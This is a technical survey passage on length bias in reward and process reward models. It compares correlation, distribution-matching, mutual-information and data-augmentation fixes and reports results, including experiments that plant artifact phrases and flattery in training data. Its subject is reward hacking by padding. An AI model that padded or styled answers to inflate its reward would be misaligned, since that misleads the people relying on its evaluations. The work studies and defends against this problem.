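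Training fits only the sum of the two scores to the votes. The correlation and orthogonality terms, which ALBM also uses, push the effect of length out of the quality score and into the length score. Setting $w_Q$ to zero would satisfy both terms, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights to prevent this. After training, they discard the length head. For example, if a preferred answer led by 2 points and 1.5 of those came from the length head, it would now lead by 0.5.

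The reward models were trained from Vicuna-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The longer answer was preferred in 66% of the test pairs.

| | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Rank correlation with length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% | 0.422 |
| Correlation term only | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% | −0.04 |
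| Correlation and orthogonality terms | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% | 0.008 |

The rank correlation almost disappeared, although the loss targets only the Pearson correlation. Accuracy fell by less than a point, but the quality head still did worse than chance when people had preferred the shorter answer. These accuracies imply that it scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs. The uncorrected model did so in 78%, and the annotators preferred the longer answer in 66%.

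A reward model's scores can have a near-zero correlation with length even when the model clearly tends to score the longer of two answers higher, because the correlation pools answers to different questions, while each choice is between answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues also compute the training correlation separately for preferred and rejected answers, so preferred answers as a group can still be longer and score higher than rejected ones.

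Chen and colleagues trained policies on ODIN's quality score and used GPT-4 to compare the best policies at each average length. From 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's policies were always ahead of the competing ones, which were trained with a length penalty, a cap on the reward and a larger search for good settings. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred ODIN's.

Other methods use the same kind of loss. FiMi-RM applies it to a fitted curve of length, and Zheng and colleagues use squared correlations with step length in CoLD's joint loss.

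### Zero correlation without independence

Suppose a PRM gives scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 to four steps of 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens. The average score is 0.7 and the average length is 50, so the numerator of the Pearson formula is

$$(0.2)(-30) + (-0.2)(-10) + (-0.2)(10) + (0.2)(30) = -6 + 2 - 2 + 6 = 0$$

The correlation between length and score is zero here, as are the rank correlations, yet anyone who knows a step's length can predict its score exactly. Padding a 60-token step to 80 tokens would raise its score by 0.4, and the correlation loss would not prevent this.

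A bias that rises and then levels off, like the curve Zhao and colleagues fitted, causes a milder version of this problem. A model can reach zero correlation with length by subtracting a straight line from the curve, but medium-length answers then score too high, and the shortest and longest score too low.

### Matching the scores of short and long answers

Independence is a stricter condition than zero correlation. It requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same at every length.

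*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to make the score independent of length. In the paper, a predictor is counterfactually invariant to a property if changing that property would leave the predictor's output for each text the same. Developers can't test this for length with ordinary data, which don't include the same answer at two lengths. But under some assumptions about how the data arose, an invariant score must also be statistically independent of length, and training can enforce that independence.

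A score can be independent of length without being invariant to padding. Suppose algebra steps score 0.5 when short and 0.6 when padded, while geometry steps score 0.6 when short and 0.5 when padded. If both kinds are equally common, short and long steps have the same distribution of scores, even though padding changes the score of every step.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the idea to reward models for whole answers. They sort the answers into $M$ bins by length and penalise differences between the bins:

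$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions. It is the largest difference between their average values of the same function, across a large family of smooth functions. MMD is positive even when two groups have the same average score but different spreads.

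The penalty can miss a dependence on length if the bins are too wide. In the example with four steps, one bin per length gives a nonzero penalty, because four of the six pairs of bins have different scores. With only two bins, the short steps have scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and so do the long ones, so the penalty is zero even though the score still depends on length.

The method can match hidden representations instead of scores. This is stricter, because if a representation is independent of length, any score calculated from it is too. Wang and colleagues describe both versions of the penalty, but their final formula uses scores.

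Wang and colleagues tested the method on length by training reward models and policies from Llama-3 8B on Alpaca data. Across many settings, policies trained with the MMD penalty had higher win rates than those trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They also had each reward model rank 50 answers per question. Larger values of $\lambda$ moved shorter answers up the ranking, which they interpret as a reduction in bias. This interpretation holds only up to a point. A ranking independent of length would have the same average length at every rank, so the correction has gone too far if the shortest answers come first.

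Li and colleagues object that Wang and colleagues' penalty is too restrictive and can give genuinely different answers nearly the same score. They describe it as matching the scores of preferred and rejected answers, which would directly oppose the preference loss. This description is wrong, because the penalty matches scores across length bins. The objection is still partly valid, because if longer answers win more often, matching the bins also reduces the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers.

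### Limiting the information about length

Li and colleagues' own method, DIR, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only if the two are independent. In the example with four steps, the score takes two equally common values and length determines which one, so the mutual information is 1 bit even though the correlation is zero.

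DIR's training goal combines two such quantities:

$$\max\; I(\text{prediction};\, q, x_1, x_2) - \lambda\, I(\text{prediction};\, b)$$

The prediction is which of two answers scores higher, and $b$ is a label for the bias. Training should make the prediction depend on the content of the answers and reveal nothing about $b$. Neither quantity is practical to calculate exactly, so Li and colleagues replace each with a bound:

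1. They maximise a lower bound on the content term. Apart from a constant, this bound is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed, so this half of the method is ordinary reward model training.
2. They minimise an upper bound on the bias term. The prediction is calculated from the hidden representations of the two answers, so it can't contain more information about $b$ than they do. It is therefore enough to remove the information from the representations.
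3. To estimate how much information is there, they train a small classifier to predict $b$ from the difference between the two representations. They then compare the log-probability it gives to the true label with the average log-probability it gives to labels from other pairs in the batch.

For example, suppose both labels are equally common, and the classifier is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Its average log-probability is −0.33 for the true labels and −1.20 for the shuffled ones, so the estimate is 0.88. The true mutual information would be 0.37 in the same units, which shows how loose the bound can be. With a poor classifier, the estimate can also be too low. A classifier that always answers 50% gives an estimate of zero, whatever the representations contain. Li and colleagues therefore update the classifier in every training batch. (The debiasing loss printed in the paper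 has a minus sign that would increase the information about length. Their explanation makes clear that they mean to reduce it.)

Predicting exact token counts from the representations proved too hard, so $b$ only records whether the preferred answer is longer. This loses much of the advantage over correlation. In the example with four steps, the longer step scores higher in two comparisons, the shorter one scores higher in two, and two are ties, so knowing which step is longer doesn't help predict which scores higher. The loss might still remove such a pattern because it acts on the whole hidden representation, but the label doesn't directly train the model to do so.

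*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a related adversarial approach. It splits the representation into a part that should determine the preference and a part that should not. An adversary learns to predict the reward from the second part, and training reverses the adversary's gradient to make that part less useful for predicting the reward.

### DIR's results

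On RM-Bench, DIR's scores had a correlation of 0.468 with length, the lowest of the methods Li and colleagues compared but not far below the standard reward model's 0.533. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), a standard model trained from Gemma-2B had a correlation of 0.488 on the benchmark's hard split. The small drop from the standard model in Li and colleagues' comparison does not prove that DIR failed, because DIR's label compares two answers to the same question, while the pooled correlation also includes differences between questions, which the loss does not target.

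Strengthening the correction by increasing $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 raised accuracy on the hard split from 47.9% to 64.4% but lowered it on the easy split from 88.9% to 74.9%. The average over all three difficulty splits was almost unchanged, at 70.1% and 70.2%. The increase also lowered accuracy on RewardBench, so Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments.

A lower correlation does not always mean a better reward model. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues trained on data in which they had added flattery to some answers. Removing length bias alone gave a correlation of 0.424 and an accuracy of 44.3% on the hard split. Removing both length bias and flattery raised the correlation to 0.445 and the accuracy to 46.9%.

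They then trained two policies with PPO against each reward model. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against a version of GPT-4.

| Reward for PPO | Benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B | Benchmarks, Llama-3-8B | Win rate, Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate, Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 62.8% | 55.7% | – | – |
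| Skywork, no length correction | 63.3% | 56.9% | 13.2% | 3.9% |
| Penalty of 0.001 per token | 61.4% | 56.5% | – | – |
| Product of experts | 63.1% | 57.9% | 11.4% | 3.3% |
| ALBM | 63.9% | 57.7% | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| DIR | 66.2% | 59.3% | 19.7% | 5.5% |

DIR came first in every column. About three quarters of its gain over the baseline for Llama-3.1-8B comes from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions on which accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was 0.9 points. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so a change in how it phrases short answers may explain much of the TriviaQA gain. DIR's lead over ALBM is more convincing than its gain over the baseline, because DIR was ahead on all nine benchmarks.

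The policy trained with DIR also wrote shorter answers on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. Its answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 722 for ALBM and 754 for the baseline. The fixed penalty did badly on the benchmarks, but Li and colleagues tested only one value of it.

### When correct answers really are longer

All three kinds of loss can remove real signal. Suppose a PRM scores 100 short steps, of which 40 are correct, and 100 long steps, of which 80 are correct. A perfect PRM would accept 40 short steps and 80 long ones. A PRM whose score is independent of length has to accept the same share of both. If it accepts 60 of each, it accepts at least 20 wrong short steps and rejects at least 20 correct long ones.

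No other acceptance rate avoids the problem. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) proves that if a classifier's decisions must be independent of a person's group, its error rate in at least one group must be at least half the difference between the groups' true rates. Here that difference is 40 points, so the PRM must be wrong about at least 20% of the short steps or at least 20% of the long ones. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a similar lower bound on the combined error. More training data would not help, because the limit follows from requiring independence.

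The PRM could still rank steps of the same length perfectly. The errors would appear when it compares candidates of different lengths, which is when length debiasing is supposed to help.

Requiring only zero correlation causes the same kind of damage. In this example, a perfect PRM's scores would have a correlation of about 0.41 with whether a step is long, and a correlation loss would penalise the PRM for that correlation.

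Longer answers can also be less likely to be correct. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examines a critic, a model that estimates how likely an answer is to succeed, on 16,384 sampled answers. The critic's average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit, while accuracy fell slightly more, from 0.92 to 0.14. Most of the fall in score therefore reflects a real fall in accuracy, and removing all of it would give answers that reached the limit the same average score as the shortest ones.

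### Conditioning on quality or on the question

A loss can preserve true signal by comparing only answers of the same quality. It then requires the score to be independent of length among correct steps and, separately, among incorrect steps. The perfect PRM in the example meets this condition because it scores every correct step 1 and every incorrect step 0 at either length.

The right condition depends on how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues show that if readers judge a finished text, and a hidden common cause links the unwanted property to their judgement, an invariant score is independent of that property across all texts. If someone wrote the text to express a given label, the score is independent of the property only among texts with the same label.

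They tested this on product reviews written to explain a rating. They changed common words such as "the" to carry an artificial signal correlated with the rating, trained classifiers, and then reversed the signal in each review. With the penalty applied within each rating, reversing the signal changed 1.4% of predictions. With the overall penalty, it changed 2.8% at best, and the classifier with that result was also less accurate. In a test with natural reviews, the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive to the unwanted property.

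Veitch and colleagues' theory seems to favour the overall penalty for reward models, because people vote on a text after it is written. However, the theory also assumes that the parts of a text that length doesn't influence are statistically independent of length, and they warn that their procedure discards too much information when this is false. The assumption is doubtful for reward models, because adding useful content usually makes a text longer.

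Wang and colleagues tried both an overall penalty and a penalty within each group, using the votes to divide answers into preferred and rejected groups. They trained on data in which "Yes, you are right." began the preferred answer 80% of the time, then sampled 50 answers to each test question. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of questions with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the overall penalty and 19.8% with the penalty within each group. On film reviews, however, the penalty within groups lowered average accuracy from the ordinary model's 74% to about 60%, while the overall penalty raised it to 88%.

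Conditioning on votes rather than true quality can also preserve length bias. If annotators chose some answers because they were long, those answers count as high quality, and the loss allows them to keep higher scores. For a PRM, step labels are a better guide to quality, although Zheng and colleagues argue that these labels also contain a verbosity bias.

Selection compares only candidates for the same question, so a loss meant to improve selection should condition on the question and target the correlation between score and length among that question's candidates. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) does something similar when evaluating policies. It standardises the scores and lengths for each question, fits a straight line to the results and subtracts the length effect.

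Preference datasets often have only two answers per question, which makes it harder to use the correlation between score and length within a question during training. With two points, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. A developer can instead correlate the difference in score with the difference in length across many pairs, since taking differences cancels whatever the two answers share.

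DIR conditions on both the question and the vote. Its label records whether the longer answer won, so a prediction that carries no information about the label must be equally accurate whether the longer or the shorter answer won. A model that agreed with every vote would meet this requirement however often longer answers won. This is a more sensible target than zero pooled correlation, as long as the votes are sound.

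### Batch size

These losses estimate how much score depends on length from one training batch at a time, so they share FiMi-RM's problem with small batches. Even when scores and lengths are unrelated, their average absolute correlation is about 0.21 in a batch of 16 answers and 0.07 in a batch of 128. The loss then pushes the model to correct a correlation that arose by chance.

Large models usually train on several processors, each handling part of the batch. Chen and colleagues trained on eight processors with a batch size of 128, so each would have had only 16 examples. They therefore collected the scores and lengths from all processors before computing the correlation.

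Distribution matching needs even more data, because it divides the batch into bins. A batch of 256 answers in 10 equally full bins has about 26 answers per bin and 45 pairs of bins to compare. Splitting each bin into preferred and rejected answers leaves about 13 per group. Fewer bins give steadier estimates but can obscure a pattern, as the two-bin example showed. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to demographic bias, they merged similar groups into 60 bins to balance detail against the number of examples per batch.

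DIR depends less on any single batch because its classifier keeps what it learned from earlier ones. Li and colleagues used batches of 128, and training took 67 minutes instead of 50. For conditional independence, earlier methods fit a new regression in every batch, which makes their estimates unstable. The method in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) fits the regression once before training, possibly on much more data than a batch contains, and then needs only a simpler independence penalty in each batch.

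## Training on pairs that differ in length but not in quality

The losses in the previous section add a term that measures how strongly scores depend on length. Developers can instead keep the ordinary loss and change the training data so that a reward model relying on length fits the data poorly. Singhal and colleagues tried an early form of this in 2023. In preliminary experiments, they found that augmenting the preference data weakened the correlation between scores and length, although the augmentation did not target length.

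### One question, three answers

Suppose the problem is to find the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 3 hours. A short correct answer divides 180 by 3 and gives 60 km/h in 10 words. A padded answer restates the problem and does the same division in 40 words. A wrong answer, also 40 words long, multiplies the numbers and gives 540 km/h.

A biased reward model that gives 2 points for correctness and 0.05 per word would score these answers 2.5, 4.0 and 2.0. The table compares this model's loss on each pair with the loss of a model that gives 2 points for correctness and ignores length.

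| Pair | Label | Loss, biased model | Loss, unbiased model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short correct, long wrong | Short correct wins | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Padded correct, long wrong | Padded correct wins | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Short correct, padded correct | Tie | 0.95 | 0.69 |

A tied pair has a target probability of 0.50. Its loss is the average of the loss if the first answer had won and the loss if the second had won, and it is lowest when both answers get the same score.

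A developer who wants padding to lower the score slightly might label the short correct answer as the winner over the padded one. The Bradley–Terry loss would then keep falling as the gap between their scores grew, from 0.31 at 1 point to 0.05 at 3 points, so training would keep widening the gap. Setting the target probability that the short answer wins to 0.60 avoids this, because the loss is then lowest at a gap of 0.41 points. The pair with two long answers also matters, because without it a model could fit the other two wins by always choosing the shorter answer.

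Fein and colleagues set a similar target for their corrections. Length should not affect the scores of equally correct answers, though scores may still correlate with length overall.

For a PRM, the three texts can serve as steps with labels of 1, 1 and 0. These labels equalise the scores of the two correct steps only indirectly. If those steps score 0.80 and 0.90, the loss pulls both scores towards 1, and the gap closes only as they approach it.

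### Answers from other questions

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) create new pairs without rewriting any answers. They distinguish how well an answer fits its question from "context-free artifacts" such as length, formatting and stock phrases, which don't depend on the question. If both answers were written for an unrelated question, a preference between them can only come from artifacts.

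For each question, they take its two answers and the answers to two other randomly chosen questions. The six answers form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. The other 14 get labels by rule:

- In eight pairs, only one answer belongs to the question, and that answer wins, even if annotators had rejected it in the original pair.
- In six pairs, neither answer belongs to the question, and the label is a tie.

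The reward model, trained from Gemma-2-9B, takes a question and two answers and predicts the probability that the first answer is better. The target is 1 if the first is better, 0 if the second is better, and 0.5 if they are equally good. The usual loss for such targets is cross-entropy.

Most of the new pairs are so easy that a model would learn little from them, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half and kept those on which its prediction was off by at least 0.2. A pair labeled a tie passes this filter only if the ordinary model gave one of the off-topic answers at least a 70% chance of winning, which suggests that an artifact had influenced it. The kept pairs and the 700,000 original pairs total 2.4 million. In the original data, the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time, and the new pairs brought that share closer to 50%.

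| RewardBench accuracy | Chat | Chat, hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

In best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval, the average chosen answer shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by starting 10% of the preferred training answers with "Sure, here is the response:". When they added the phrase to some best-of-N candidates, RRM chose those candidates less often than the ordinary model did.

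The loss of 4 points on reasoning is a concern for anyone choosing between solutions. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect mathematics and code less, which would explain an unchanged score but not a lower one.

They also claim to prove that training on the augmented data removes the influence of artifacts on the preference. This claim is too strong, because every new pair contains at least one off-topic answer, while best-of-N compares only on-topic ones. A flexible model could fit the data by scoring answers on length only when both are on topic, and the original pairs would still push it towards doing so. The trained model didn't simply do this, since the answers it chose were much shorter.

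The ties seem to have contributed little. When Liu and colleagues left them out and trained a policy with DPO on the resulting preferences, its length-controlled win rate was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and its answers were just as long. Most of the improvement apparently came from teaching the reward model that an answer to the question is better than an answer to a different question.

### Rewriting either the length or the content

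Other methods generate new on-topic text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to generate altered answers according to a predefined causal graph of answer attributes. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, use two kinds of rewrite aimed at length. A content-fixed rewrite keeps the meaning and changes the length, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. A length-fixed rewrite changes the substance, for example by removing details or replacing facts, but keeps the answer in the same one of five length groups.

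They began with the collection of preference pairs that RRM also used, and sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 474,000 content-fixed and 471,000 length-fixed pairs from them. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Discard the human labels and let a reference reward model pick a winner in each original pair.
2. Replace one answer with a content-fixed rewrite that matches the other's length, and check whether the winner changes.
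3. Call the pair biased if more than half of such rewrites change the winner. This was true of 47.4% of pairs. The figure doesn't describe preference data in general, because the sample contained only pairs with a longer winner.
4. For biased pairs, train on the comparisons that changed, with the new winner as the label. Add pairs in which an original answer beats its degraded length-fixed rewrite.

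If the reference model ranked a long answer $A$ above a short answer $B$, but ranked $B$ above a shortened version $A'$, the training set labels $B$ as better than $A'$. That label comes from the biased model's ranking of two answers of matched length. No person has confirmed it, and it can contradict the original human vote.

The loss is a ranking loss with a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; m - r(q,x^+) + r(q,x^-)\big)$$

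It falls to zero once the winner leads by $m$ points, so unlike the Bradley–Terry loss it doesn't keep widening the gap.

Kim and colleagues argue that repeated training on pairs of equal length makes the model rely on content. These pairs can strengthen its use of content, but they don't directly discourage it from using length. In the train example, a bonus of 0.05 per word adds 2 points to both 40-word answers, so the gap between their scores doesn't change. Only a comparison between texts of different lengths can penalise the bonus, and the training set doesn't include the obvious one, $A$ against $A'$.

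Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model with 3 billion parameters and compared it with ODIN. They tested for length bias using votes where people preferred a much shorter answer. They also tried LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

| Accuracy | RewardBench, average | RewardBench, chat | RewardBench2 | Shorter answer preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 48.6% | 71.8% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
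| ODIN | 49.6% | 49.9% | 21.9% | 46.3% |
| New pairs, LoRA | 49.7% | 73.2% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| New pairs, full fine-tuning | 50.6% | 49.1% | 27.6% | 49.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without compromising general performance. The table supports only the claim about length. Random scoring would get about 50% on RewardBench, 25% on RewardBench2 and 50% on the length test, and the fully fine-tuned model's results are close to all three. The uncorrected model was at least good at chat, and the correction removed that ability. However, a policy trained against the corrected model raised its length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%, which would be surprising if the reward contained no information about quality.

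### Ties with random labels

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain mathematically why preference training picks up features such as length and why ties help. They study DPO for a simple policy whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of features. With one quality feature and one length feature, let $c$ be the preferred answer's lead in quality and $s$ its lead in length. If the score gaps are small, training on unlimited data ends at weights $\theta_c$ and $\theta_s$ that satisfy

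$$E[c^2]\,\theta_c + E[cs]\,\theta_s = \tfrac{2}{\beta}E[c], \qquad E[cs]\,\theta_c + E[s^2]\,\theta_s = \tfrac{2}{\beta}E[s]$$

Length can get a nonzero weight in two ways. Moya and colleagues speak of mean spurious bias when preferred answers are longer on average, so that $E[s]$ is not zero. They speak of correlation leakage when leads in quality and length go together, so that $E[cs]$ is not zero. The following weights result if $\beta$, $E[c^2]$ and $E[s^2]$ are all 1, $E[cs]$ is 0.5 and $E[c]$ is 0.2:

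| Average lead in length, $E[s]$ | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

In the last row, preferred answers are on average no longer than rejected ones, and the correlation alone produces a preference for short text. Balancing the average lengths in a dataset therefore does not guarantee that the bias is gone.

Under the paper's theorem, length gets a nonzero weight "generically", meaning outside special cases. The middle row is an important special case, in which annotators respond only to quality, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the features capture quality completely. In this simple setting, length gets weight only if one of those conditions fails, for example because annotators like length in itself or because length is a proxy for a part of quality that the features don't capture.

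More data of the same kind would not change these weights, which were calculated assuming unlimited data. The model does no harm as long as length and quality stay related as they were in training. If that relationship changes, the resulting error remains no matter how large the training set was.

Tie training adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in the unwanted feature, with the winner of each chosen at random. It uses the ordinary DPO loss. Because the labels are random, the loss on a tie is on average the same as with a target of 0.50, which RRM uses for its ties. In the equations, ties increase $E[s^2]$ relative to all the other terms. Suppose a developer adds one tie for every ordinary pair in the first row of the table, and the ties have length differences twice as large. This is equivalent to raising $E[s^2]$ from 1 to 5. The weight on length falls from 0.27 to 0.04, and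 the weight on quality rises from 0.27 to 0.38.

With a share $\alpha$ of ordinary pairs, and mean squared length differences of $\lambda_0$ in ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in ties, the paper gives an upper limit on how much of the length weight remains:

$$\frac{|\theta_s^{\text{mix}}|}{|\theta_s|} \le \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

In this example, the limit is 0.20 and the actual ratio is 0.16. A few ties with large length differences can have as much effect as many ties with small differences.

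Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network with artificial data. When they reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality, training on ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70%. They also trained a language model to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and the number of employees only correlated with quality in the training data.

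| Accuracy | Correlation as in training | Correlation weakened | Correlation reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Training on ties did not reduce accuracy on familiar data, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost when the correlation was reversed. The model did better with the correlation reversed than with it weakened, which is odd because any remaining reliance on the spurious features should hurt more under reversal. The test sets may differ in difficulty. The experiment is also about hotels rather than length, and Moya and colleagues acknowledge the need for tests on natural preference data.

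The main practical problem is finding ties. A developer can pad an answer to change its length, but somebody has to recognise that the two versions are equally good. Someone replying in the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, concedes that if the best developers can do is judge whether an answer looks good after careful inspection, ties can't take the model beyond that standard. Some ties also help more than others, so *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses the most useful ones from a fixed pool when the training budget is limited.

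### Length instructions

Treating a short and a long answer as tied makes sense only if the user doesn't care about length. Zhao and colleagues point out that in summarisation and open-ended question answering, people usually rate thorough explanations with evidence above brief, vague answers. A difference in length that wouldn't matter for the train question may therefore matter for these tasks.

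In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai and colleagues (2026) separate people's preferences about meaning from their requirements about length. They found that fine-tuned models consistently struggle to follow length instructions, even though length strongly affects reward models.

Their response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model learns from data augmented for this purpose. A comparison conditioned on the response keeps the answer $x$ fixed and lets two versions of the question compete:

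$$P(q_1 \succ q_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(q_1,x) - r(q_2,x)\big)$$

For example, the 40-word answer about the train fits "answer in at least 30 words" better than "answer in at most 20 words". Both sides of the pair contain the same answer, so a general bonus for long text cancels out. The model has to compare the answer's length with the instruction to get the label right.

Cai and colleagues use this idea to train both a reward model and a version of DPO. They report less length bias and better adherence to length instructions across several models and datasets. The approach depends on the model applying what it learns to questions that don't mention length. A model could learn to obey length instructions and still favour long answers when a question has none, so ordinary questions are the more important test.

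### How rewritten pairs can mislead

If padding changes an answer's quality, the tie label is wrong, and replacing it with random labels doesn't fix the problem. Suppose the rewriting model introduces small mistakes that make padded answers worth 0.2 points less on average. To give both versions the same score, the reward model has to add a length bonus of 0.2. If the rewriting model adds useful explanation worth 0.2 points, the reward model has to learn a length penalty. Errors do less damage when they favor the longer and shorter answers equally often, and Moya and colleagues found that pairs of nearly equal quality also work.

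Filters may miss too many rewrites that change the meaning. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check whether rewrites intended to keep the content fixed had preserved the meaning, and it removed fewer than 1% of them. Zheng and colleagues checked similar rewrites by hand and found that almost 5% had changed the meaning. The comparison is rough because the texts and rewriting models differ, but it suggests that the classifier missed some changes in meaning.

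A reward model can also learn to judge answers by the rewriting model's style. In about half of Kim and colleagues' training pairs, the preferred answer is an original and the rejected one is a version degraded by GPT-4o-mini, so a reward model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising GPT-4o-mini's phrasing. Labelling ties at random prevents this for those pairs, because the rewritten answer is preferred half the time. For other pairs, a developer can rewrite both answers, as Reber and colleagues do when they measure length effects. RRM avoids the problem by using only existing text.

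The reward model is most likely to overcorrect when the longer answer loses in every new pair. Moya and colleagues warn that labelling ties in a single direction introduces its own bias. Adding pairs in which a complete long answer beats an incomplete short one would keep the model from treating brevity as a sign of quality.

### Finding the biases automatically

Most of these methods require developers to know or guess which bias they want to remove. The exceptions use answers to other questions, as RRM does and as Moya and colleagues suggest for ties when the bias is unknown. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to find candidate biases. The model reads two answers and describes, in plain language, behaviours that may explain why one scored higher, such as restating the question. To test a description, the researchers add the behaviour to the lower-scoring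 answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls. They then use DPO to train the model to favour descriptions that pass.

For one of the three reward models studied, this training raised the share of descriptions that passed both tests from 32.3% to 48.4%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o. More than half still failed at least one test, so a developer should test each description before using it to change the data.

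He and colleagues then select behaviours that seem unrelated to quality and insert them into answers that people had rejected, leaving the preferred answers unchanged. They fine-tune the reward model on the new pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and report that it does better on tests of reward hacking and largely keeps its general ability. But the inserted behaviour and the rewriting appear only in the rejected answers, so the data can teach the model to penalise a harmless behaviour or to recognise rewritten text.

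In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues change only how much weight each existing pair gets. They trained a reward model from Gemma-2-9B and then sampled many slightly different versions of its weights. Across these versions they measured how the loss on each training pair varies together with the loss on a benchmark:

$$\chi_j = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the benchmark loss, $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. The susceptibility $\chi_j$ estimates how the benchmark loss would change if pair $j$ had more weight. If versions of the model that fit a pair unusually well also do well on the benchmark, $\chi_j$ is negative, and giving that pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

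Wang and colleagues used the RM-Bench benchmark and specified that the loss should fall on its hard split, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and rise on its easy split, where the right answer does. They solved for the pair weights that should produce this change and retrained the model. In a finer version, they set separate targets for each of five domains.

| Accuracy | Easy split | Same style | Hard split | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench2 |
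| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between the easy and hard splits shrank from 45 to 17 points. The score on the hard split rose by almost exactly as much as the score on the easy split fell, so the model relied less on style without becoming better at recognising correct answers. The version with fifteen targets improved overall on RM-Bench, but RM-Bench was also used to set its weights. It lost 4.3 points on RewardBench2, which was not used to set them.

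Reweighting leaves no traces of a rewriting model, and developers can inspect which pairs it affects. With three targets, accuracy collapsed on safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by removing them. The weights also worked without recalculation for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly for Llama-3.1-8B, so they seem to reflect the data as well as the model used to calculate them.

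## Whether length debiasing improves the choice of steps and solutions

Most of the corrections described so far were designed for reward models that score whole answers. To test whether correcting a PRM leads to better choices, Zheng and colleagues used their method CoLD, which combines a length penalty, a bias estimator and joint training of the estimator and the PRM. They trained the PRM on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model specialised in mathematics. For each question, they used its scores to choose one of 16 solutions by the minimum rule.

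### Best-of-16 accuracy

The table shows accuracy and the mean length of the chosen solutions, without and with CoLD.

| Policy | MATH500 | GSM-Plus | Average accuracy | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% → 49.2% | 71.0% → 73.8% | 57.9% → 61.5% | 440 → 258 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0% → 37.2% | 59.5% → 61.4% | 48.2% → 49.3% | 445 → 308 |
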